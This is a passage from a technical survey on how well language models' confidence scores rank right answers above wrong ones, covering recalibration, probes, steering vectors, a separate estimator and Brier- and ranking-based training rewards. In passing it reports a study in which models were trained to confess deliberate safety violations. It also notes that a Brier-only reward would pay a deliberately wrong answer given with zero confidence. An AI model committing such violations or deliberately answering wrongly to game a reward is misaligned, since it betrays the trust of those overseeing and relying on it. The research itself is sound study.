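2. Have every stage score both sets, using the same prompt and counting only the probability of the valid options.
3. Compare AUROC between stages on each set, then fit Platt scaling for each stage and compare the Brier loss on new questions.
4. Repeat the scoring with the chat template, to separate its effect from that of the weights.

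Two sets of answers are necessary because a model usually answers with the option it considers most likely. With four options, its score for its own answer is then at least 0.25, while another model may give the same answer a score near zero. Using only one model's answers would therefore treat the two models differently. Another solution is to score every option of every question, but this also tests how well the model ranks the options within a question.

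Confidence is harder to compare between base and tuned models when answers are open-ended. One could ask both models whether a given answer is true, but Kadavath and colleagues found that base models judge this poorly without worked examples, so both models would need the same examples in the prompt. One could also compare the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but these depend on wording, and a tuned model may give a low probability to a correct answer that is not in its usual style.

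With 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014. Scoring the same answers with both models should estimate the difference between them more precisely than scoring separate samples, because an unusually hard set of questions affects both. Detecting a loss as small as the 0.021 after DPO in Xie and colleagues' averages would probably still take several thousand answers.

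Some studies come close to this test. Kim and Kang scored fixed answers twice, but changed the prompt instead of the model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) recalibrates a tuned model using a base model's confidence instead of labelled answers. This reduced ECE on medical questions from 0.252 to 0.054 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *DiCal* (2026) plots reliability diagrams for a base model and for versions of it trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. The last two studies have the models needed for the test, but they tabulate calibration errors and Brier scores, which don't show the effect on the ranking.

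## Adding information the confidence score lacks

If the model's weights stay fixed, a better ranking than any function of the confidence score s can provide requires a second signal z, such as the subject of the question or the agreement among repeated samples. The signal is useless if, for every answer,

P(answer is right | s, z) = P(answer is right | s)

The best score that uses both is then q(s), which can be computed from s alone. If the two sides differ, the same swapping argument as for q shows that the best ranking follows the left side, and no function of s can reproduce that ranking.

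The gain can be large, as with the model that confuses minutes with hours and whose confidence is always 0.8. Dey and colleagues calculate that its Brier loss of 0.16 is entirely grouping loss if the second signal identifies the questions about time. Using this signal in the score would reduce the loss to zero and raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

A signal can also predict correctness on its own but add little to the existing score. In tests for *Pinocchio*, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.566. Adding length to the model's stated confidence raised AUROC from 0.610 to 0.649.

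### The question itself

The subject of a question is often the easiest extra signal to obtain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about geography and 100 about law, always with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.8. An engineer can fit one calibration map for all the answers or a separate map for each subject.

| Subject | Original confidence | Right answers | One shared map | Separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
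| Geography | 0.9 | 45 of 50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Geography | 0.8 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Law | 0.9 | 30 of 50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.8 | 20 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **ECE** | 0.175 | | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | 0.59 | | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| **Brier loss** | 0.245 | | 0.214 | 0.183 |

All the maps are strictly increasing, so AUROC within each subject stays at 0.60. Separate maps raise the pooled AUROC because they rank every geography answer above every law answer. A system that answers half of the questions would be right 85% of the time instead of 75%. Someone who asks only about law would see better calibration but the same ranking.

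The shared map also makes the geography scores, which were perfectly calibrated, too low. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, warn that simple recalibration can increase the error for some kinds of input. To address this, they train a second model to reject the inputs that a simple map fits badly. But rejecting inputs to improve calibration can lower accuracy. For example, the system might drop answers with a confidence of 0.7 that are right 99% of the time and keep others with the same confidence that are right 70% of the time.

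Grimbly tested separate maps for different languages on 500 multiple-choice questions. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Fitting Platt scaling separately for each language cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, without changing AUROC within a language. Before recalibration, a model that answered its most confident questions first could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. Afterwards the share was 7.5%, measured on the test half of the data. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. Separate maps would help a system that chooses among questions in all the languages, because they lower the confidence of African-language answers relative to English ones.

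A finer version of temperature scaling predicts a temperature for each question from the model's hidden states. If the leading option is ahead by 2 in log-odds on one two-option question and by 1.5 on another, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.82. Predicted temperatures of 2 for the first question and 1 for the second change them to 0.73 and 0.82, reversing their order. With two options, a shared temperature cannot reverse the order. Even a predicted temperature cannot lower the leading option's confidence below 0.5, so it cannot give a score of 0.4 to questions the model usually gets wrong.

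Questions can also belong to several groups at once. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group, including overlapping ones. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* corrects the scores in rounds, each of which lowers the Brier loss. In each round, the basic version finds a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ, then replaces the confidence with the accuracy. This lowers the loss by the share of answers affected times the squared difference. For the law answers scored 0.9 in the example, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. In practice the accuracies are estimates, so a correction based on a small group may fail on new questions.

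Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) prove in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they contain information about the score's errors that the existing groups lack. They tested groups based on the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before its answers. Another language model labelled each piece of reasoning for features such as expressing uncertainty, revising an earlier claim or checking a step.

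One of their examples concerns computer-security answers with a confidence of 70 to 80% after calibration by topic. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so these scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 90.6% otherwise. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group, and that this feature alone would separate right answers from wrong ones in this confidence range with an AUROC of about 0.76.

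Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the overall gains were smaller. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups cut the Brier loss by 4.5 to 15.0% on four question sets. Calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so most of the reduction probably came from separating answers that had shared a score. The method only requires features of the written reasoning to correlate with mistakes, even if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

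### Self-evaluation and agreement among samples

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it judges its own answer. It comes from the same weights as the answer but a different prompt, so it may contain information that the answer's token probabilities lack, but results are uneven. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) collected P(True) scores on 57,500 prompts and found that most models' scores cluster at one or both ends of the scale. This clustering alone need not harm the ranking. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), however, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.60 on TriviaQA for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model.

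The same test included semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. Its AUROC rose from 0.58 at a sampling temperature of 0.3 to 0.73 at 1.4, with margins of about 0.05 on each. At low temperatures the samples seldom differ, so they provide little information beyond the answer itself.

Del and colleagues tested how stated confidence and agreement combine. Three open reasoning models answered each question from 17 tasks several times and stated a confidence every time. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer and computed the share of samples that gave it and the average confidence stated in those samples. The combined score is the plain average of the two. The table gives AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

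| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight. The gain from one sample to two must come from the scores, because the second sample doesn't make the answers more accurate. When two samples disagree, the procedure picks one at random, so the chosen answer is right as often as a single sample would be.

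Stated confidence and agreement between samples can each catch errors that the other misses. A model may state 95% for each of two conflicting answers, and only the disagreement shows that something is wrong. It may also give the same wrong answer twice but state a low confidence both times. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence breaks the ties.

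The pattern didn't hold for the law questions, where stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.594 even with eight samples, and eight-sample agreement (0.668) beat the two-sample combination (0.654). Del and colleagues did not measure ECE, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement moves in coarse steps. An average of the two isn't a probability either, but Platt scaling could calibrate it without changing how it ranks answers.

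Agreement is less useful on hard questions with long answers. In one test in *Pinocchio*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 700 hard questions ten times each and got about a fifth right. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.477 and semantic entropy 0.476, both slightly worse than chance, and taking 40 samples made no difference to semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the same procedure reached an AUROC of 0.740.

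The paper gives two reasons for the failure. The model often repeated the same faulty reasoning in every sample, and the tool that grouped answers by meaning had been trained on short sentences and handled long answers badly. The first problem affects sampling wherever tuning has sharply reduced the diversity of a model's answers.

### Hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain information about whether its answer is correct that its confidence score doesn't reflect. Researchers usually look for this information with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

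In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained such probes on base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, then fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across groups of questions. The average outputs for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If both sets of outputs were normally distributed with equal spread, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91.

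In the same study, Miao and Ungar also fitted probes to predict the model's stated confidence. The weights of the two kinds of probe pointed in almost unrelated directions. They conclude that the model contains the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

They then tested whether they could control stated confidence directly. They asked each question with 11 notes in the prompt, ranging from cautious to confident. For every question, they took the average hidden state when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. The average of these differences over all questions is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model writes raises or lowers its stated confidence.

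Vectors from base models also worked on the tuned versions:

| Tuned model | Stated confidence, steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

Tuning therefore left in place a direction that controls stated confidence. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may be overconfident because they fail to express the signal, not because they have lost it. The steering results alone cannot establish this, because they show only that changing the hidden state changes the stated number, not that the hidden state differs between right and wrong answers. The vector was even built to exclude such differences. Each subtraction compares the same question under different notes, so whatever makes one question harder than another cancels out. Adding the same vector on every question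 therefore shifts stated confidence regardless of the question.

Direct evidence would come from training a probe on the tuned model's hidden states and finding that, on new questions, its AUROC is higher than that of the model's existing score. The accuracy probe that Miao and Ungar describe in detail uses a base model's hidden state from before the answer is generated, so it can estimate how hard a question is but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

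To repair calibration, Miao and Ungar used the probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question, then steered the stated confidence towards that prediction. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. They did not report AUROC. The steering strength depended only on the probe's prediction, so any new information about a question came from the probe. An engineer could therefore show users the probe's number directly.

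Using a probe to fit a new map for the old score adds no such information. Dey and colleagues propose this method for cases where labels are scarce. They train a probe on labelled questions, apply it to unlabelled ones, and fit an increasing function of the original confidence to its predictions. The system then needs only this function. The function can repair calibration even if the probe is inaccurate, provided the probe's errors average out at each confidence level. In the minutes-and-hours example, a probe that predicted 0.8 for every answer would produce the best possible map, although it could not identify any mistakes. In their experiments, better predictors sometimes lost their advantage when the researchers reduced them to a function of the old score.

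### A separate estimator

*Pinocchio* takes the information from a different model. Its developers fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and judge whether the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi 3, and kept all answers to the same question on the same side of the split between training and test data. The estimator needs no access to the answering model's probabilities or hidden states. These are its results on 1,953 test answers:

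| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without training | 0.532 | 0.110 | 0.257 |
| *Pinocchio* | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling removed most of the ECE of stated confidence but left its AUROC unchanged, while isotonic regression raised AUROC slightly. *Pinocchio* had a higher ECE than either recalibrated score but a much lower Brier loss, because it separated right answers from wrong ones far better.

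Some of this advantage comes from knowing where a question came from, as in the example of geography and law. The estimator's input includes the benchmark's name, and accuracy ranged from 17% on HLE to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Ranking the test answers by their benchmark's accuracy alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75. When the developers removed the names of the benchmark and the answering model, AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Within individual benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.793.

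The same effect distorts the comparison with sampling on the 700 hard questions. *Pinocchio* had an AUROC of 0.811 there, against 0.574 for the best sampling method, but ranking questions by benchmark accuracy alone would also give 0.81. Comparisons within a benchmark are fairer. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of reasoning and coding questions, *Pinocchio* scored 0.951, against 0.682 for the best sampling method. On chemistry questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.583 and 0.579.

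Other tests show that the estimator uses the content of the answers. On 397 questions, some models were right and others wrong, so question difficulty could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC within these questions was 0.726. *Pinocchio* might have achieved this by learning which models are more reliable, so the developers swapped answers between models while keeping the model names the same. The scores still tracked correctness, with an AUROC of 0.705.

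How well the ranking carries over depends on whether the model, benchmark or subject area is new. For thirteen models whose answers were absent from the training data, the average AUROC was 0.814, and for GPT-6 Astra it was 0.804. The probabilities were less reliable, but on four open models, Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers cut the average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076. Leaving individual benchmarks out of training barely affected the ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.875 on excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on included ones. Excluding a whole subject area lowered AUROC, and recalibration repaired the calibration but not the ranking.

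The base model is another possible source of this information. If tuning added noise to the log-odds, the base model's probabilities don't contain that noise. In the Gaussian illustration, using the base scores would restore the original AUROC. This requires access to the base model and a second calculation for every answer. The studies that recalibrate tuned models with base-model confidence report only calibration error, so the benefit for ranking remains a conjecture.

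### Do models lack the information?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that language models may lack the information to separate truths from errors reliably. They limit the claim to short factual questions that a model answers without tools, and they are most concerned with rare facts. If they are right, no probe or prompt could bring discrimination close to perfect on these questions, and systems that must answer or abstain would still have to withhold many answers to limit errors, as in their simulation.

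Probes trained in several studies to distinguish true statements from false ones generalised poorly to other kinds of statement. This is good evidence against a single "truth direction" that works for every subject, but weaker evidence that the information is missing from the model, because a probe trained on the new subject might still find it. A probe may therefore need labelled examples from each subject.

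Yona and colleagues also point to confident errors, where a model gives a wrong answer with high internal confidence. These errors limit what the confidence score can do, but another signal may still detect them, as in the minutes-and-hours example.

A third argument comes from Yona and colleagues, who report that Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess misconduct and found that the models learned to admit deliberate safety violations but not factual errors. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. But the result would be the same if the models did represent their errors and the training failed to teach them to use that information.

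In all these results, a method's AUROC is a lower bound on what the best use of the same information could achieve. The range of 0.70 to 0.85 in the survey by Yona and colleagues covers only methods that researchers have tried, so a better method could exceed it.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, that models do represent truth internally and researchers only need better probes, citing Gekhman and colleagues (2025) and Orgad and colleagues (2025) among others. Some results above support this view. In the *Pinocchio* experiments, a probe on the estimator's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.859 for its output probability and 0.749 for the number it stated. Combining the probe with the output probability gave 0.884. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, grouping questions by hidden states lowered the loss further after ordinary recalibration. The hidden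 states therefore contain some information that the output lacks. But the probe's gain over output probability was only 0.02, and the estimator's developers had trained it specifically to judge answers.

The probe on base Qwen2.5-7B suggests a much stronger signal, but it does not show that the signal persists after tuning or covers rare facts. *Pinocchio* reports an AUROC of 0.773 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of the kind that matters here, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues found. The AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench and 0.944 on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. Each figure is based on only about 100 answers, but the conjecture predicts such a difference, because a mistake in a calculation can leave traces in the written answer, whereas a wrong date for an obscure event looks much like the right one.

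## Retraining the model to restore its confidence

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the model can give different scores to answers that used to share one. For example, further supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. A gain like this has several possible explanations, each with different predictions.

If the model regained information that preference tuning destroyed, its base model should rank the same answers better than the tuned model did. If it instead learned the subject of the test, accuracy should usually rise too, and the gain should be smaller on other subjects. If its confidence began to reflect information it already had, another signal, such as a probe on its hidden states, should have ranked the answers before retraining about as well as the retrained model does.

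### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues, whose 2025 paper blames preference collapse for overconfidence, also propose a repair. The basic version of their calibration-aware fine-tuning is ordinary supervised training on multiple-choice questions, with the loss

−ln(probability of the correct letter)

A regularised version also trains the model to predict the words of the question and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty requires a target probability for every option. These targets are unknown, so the method estimates them in a loop modelled on expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to the estimates. The method first sorts the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability. It uses the accuracy in each bin as the target for the leading option and divides the remaining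 probability among the other options. It then trains the model on the log loss plus λ times the squared distance between the model's probabilities and these targets, and repeats the loop.

The penalty amounts to histogram binning during training. It sets the same target for the leading option on every question in a bin, so the model can learn which answers within a bin are wrong only from the correct labels in the log loss.

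The training set had 3,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam and a science quiz. The test set had 2,000 other questions from the same sources. Three of the four models had been tuned with DPO. The paper describes the fourth, Vicuna, as tuned with RLHF, although the appendix mentions only fine-tuning on users' conversations.

| Model | Original: ECE | Original: accuracy | Temperature scaling: ECE | Basic: ECE | Basic: accuracy | Regularised: ECE | Regularised: accuracy |
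|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.024 | 64.1% | 0.090 | 83.4% |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.038 | 44.8% | 0.047 | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.054 | 66.1% | 0.099 | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.065 | 65.1% | 0.098 | 83.0% |

The basic version cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and beat temperature scaling on all four models. But temperature scaling did better on all four under class-wise ECE, which checks the probability of every option. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions absent from training, temperature scaling had a lower ordinary ECE for Vicuna and an equal one for Llama. Xiao and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results do not show whether the ranking improved.

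The penalty seems to have done little to improve calibration. Without it, the regularised version had almost the same ECE on every model except Vicuna, and its accuracy was 3 to 23 points higher. Training on the penalty alone brought ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing.

The regularised version raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the familiar question sets but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge, so most of what it learned was specific to the familiar sets. Such a large gain on those sets from 3,000 examples could mean that some test questions closely resembled training questions.

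A later study by an overlapping team, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested calibration-aware fine-tuning on the same four models and did not reproduce the low calibration errors. On familiar exam questions, fine-tuning gave every model an ECE of about 0.24, while temperature scaling achieved 0.02 to 0.06. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 for the basic version in the original study, so the later study may simply have trained the models harder. Log loss keeps rewarding higher probabilities on the training answers, which can make a model overconfident on new questions.

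Jin and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on the exam questions. In this setup, calibration-aware fine-tuning worsened the calibration of Vicuna and Olmo 2, raising Vicuna's ECE from 0.058 to 0.175. Temperatures fitted on other material did no better for some models, and raised Llama's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251.

Their own method, CALM, adjusts the training loss so that the model spreads its probabilities more widely on held-out questions while still fitting the training answers. In the same transfer test, it lowered ECE for all four models, to between 0.038 and 0.105. But it also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama's average on five general benchmarks by 5.8 points. The main results again include no AUROC. The part of the loss that spreads probability uses no labels, so it lowers confidence without regard to whether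 the answer is right.

### Is there a non-calibratable regime?

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory of why their most accurate models have higher ECE. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. They call models below it "calibratable" and models above it "non-calibratable", because those above can become better calibrated only by giving up accuracy. The theory's bounds assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities.

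Under that assumption, no model can lie above the threshold. For any model, we can group the questions by the option it chooses. Suppose that when it chooses A, the correct answer is A 70% of the time, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%. We can replace its probabilities on all those questions with these four numbers, and do the same for the other groups. The new probabilities are perfectly calibrated for every option. The chosen answer changes only if another option is right more often within a group, so any change raises accuracy. Every model therefore has a perfectly calibrated counterpart that is at least as accurate.

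The counterpart may discriminate badly, since it has at most four levels of confidence, but the regimes are defined only by ECE and accuracy. A real network may still be unable to combine high accuracy with low ECE through its weights alone, but that would be a limit of the training method, and an engineer could get around it by recalibrating the output. Xiao and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the original tuned models, not to the accurate ones they call non-calibratable, so they did not test whether simple rescaling would have been enough.

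### Rewards built on proper scores

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence q, and reward it with

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier loss. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

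p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the reward is highest when q = p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The y term is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn the maximum reward. Damani and colleagues point out that log loss cannot simply replace the Brier loss. The average reward with accurate confidence would then be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn zero and so beat an answer with an even chance of being right.

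The Brier loss includes grouping loss, so the reward also favours giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, as far as the model can tell them apart. If it cannot, its best policy is to state its average accuracy every time.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of these, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. For comparison, they trained another copy on correctness alone. The last two columns give averages over six other question sets.

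| Training reward and confidence score | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New sets: AUROC | New sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model), stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
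| Correctness and Brier, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy slightly on HotpotQA, from 63.0% with the correctness reward to 62.1%, and raised it on the new sets from 53.9% to 56.2%.

On HotpotQA, the gain in AUROC could come entirely from better reporting of information the model already had. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than the 0.69 of the new stated confidence. The token probabilities had poor ECE, but applying a strictly increasing map to them could have improved it without changing their ranking. The model may also have learned to look for missing paragraphs, a cue the researchers had built into the questions.

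Neither explanation accounts as easily for the results on the new sets, where the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, well above every signal the researchers extracted from the correctness-trained model. A better probe might have extracted more. None of this repairs the effects of preference tuning, though, because training started from a base model that had never been preference-tuned.

Damani and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems, where the Brier reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

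### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* extends this approach by having the model state its confidence twice. The model gives the first number before any reasoning, and the target is the fraction of its sampled answers to that question that are correct. It gives the second number after answering, and the target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model receives a Brier reward for each number, along with rewards for correctness and format.

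The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for the final stated confidence on 1,000 other problems, except in the fourth row, where the model states only a confidence before answering.

| Training | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
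| Correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Brier reward after the answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Brier reward before the answer | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Both (*CALIBER*) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

For the larger model, the fourth row is a real case of good calibration with almost no discrimination. The model's Brier loss was 0.143, nearly the same as the 0.142 that a constant confidence of 82.8% would have given. The researchers also used these 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report, so the figures are probably slightly too favourable.

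Other subjects provide a fairer test, since the training data contained only mathematics. This table compares the starting model with the *CALIBER* model.

| Question set | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

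For the smaller model on GPQA, retraining corrected much of the scale of its confidence but left the ranking unchanged. The larger model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose by 0.26. Retraining on mathematics problems does not teach trivia, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only about four points, so most of the AUROC gain probably came from information the model already had. A probe on the starting model would have tested this directly, but the study did not include one.

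The study includes a control that swaps the two targets. In the larger model, the swap raised ECE on mathematics from 0.022 to 0.087 and lowered AUROC from 0.797 to 0.739. It made little difference in the smaller model. On the new subjects, the matched targets gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons and a higher AUROC in four. The control shows that the choice of target matters, but it does not show where the information comes from.

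Retraining on one subject can also damage accuracy on others. In the larger model, the Brier reward after the answer reduced GPQA accuracy from 54.0% to 42.8%, while *CALIBER* raised it to 58.0%.

### Training for selective prediction

A model that will be allowed to abstain can train on the ranking itself. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use a reward based on the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is one minus the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. They pool the answers to many questions, rank all N by stated confidence, and give the answer ranked r-th from the bottom a weight of

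1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

A right answer adds its weight to the score, and a wrong one subtracts it. With five answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. The most confident answer has the largest weight because it is included at every level of coverage.

An answer with a chance p of being right adds, on average, 2p − 1 times its weight to the reward, so the total is highest when answers are ranked by p. Because the reward depends only on ranks, applying any strictly increasing function to the confidences would leave it unchanged, so this training does not reward calibration.

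Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with pools of 1,536 answers. In the table, a lower area is better, and the accuracy columns cover only the most confident tenth of the answers.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: area | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: accuracy of top 10% | New sets: area | New sets: ECE | New sets: accuracy of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 59.1% |
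| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 52.6% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 62.0% |

The ranking reward gave the best selective prediction, and the Brier reward gave the best calibration. Luo and colleagues describe this as a tension between the two goals. The tension matters only if the model's raw confidence scores have to be used for both, because recalibration could later correct the scale of the scores learned from the ranking reward.

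The main results do not include AUROC, and the area also depends on accuracy. To control for accuracy, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all got wrong. With the ranking reward, average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 with the Brier reward. The wider gap is encouraging, but spreading out the scores would widen it without improving the ranking. AUROC on the same questions would have been a better control.

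They then tried the HotpotQA models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. No threshold met the target for the model trained on correctness alone, with or without temperature scaling. The ranking reward reached 78.9% accuracy, but on only 3.0% of the test questions, or about 38 answers. The Brier reward reached 72.2% on 1.4%, or about 18 answers. The 78.9% figure has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the sample is too small to show that one method meets the target and the other misses it.

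### Learning from the model's own judgement

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, retrain a model while it is in use, with P(True) as the teacher. In their method, SECL, an unmodified copy of the model judges the model's answer and several alternatives, and the method converts these judgements into a relative score for the answer. When the stated confidence differs from this score by more than one step on a ten-step scale, training moves it slightly towards the score. For example, if the stated confidence is 0.90 and the teacher's score is 0.30, the new target is 0.825. A detector starts a round of training on 50 questions when the model's token probabilities suggest that the subject has changed.

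The training itself uses no correct answers, but the set-up did, because each teacher's temperature was chosen to give the lowest ECE, and computing ECE requires correct answers.

The researchers ran four instruction-tuned models on a stream of 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by less than a point overall.

| Model | Stated before: ECE | Stated before: AUROC | Teacher: ECE | Teacher: AUROC | Stated after: ECE | Stated after: AUROC |
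|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.065 | 0.694 | 0.050 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.718 | 0.083 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.558 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.056 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.600 | 0.154 | 0.675 | 0.110 | 0.521 |

ECE fell below the teacher's in all four models, but AUROC rose in only one and never reached the teacher's level. For Gemma and Phi, the Brier loss after training was 0.254 and 0.251. Using each model's average accuracy as its confidence on every question would have given lower losses, 0.250 and 0.223.

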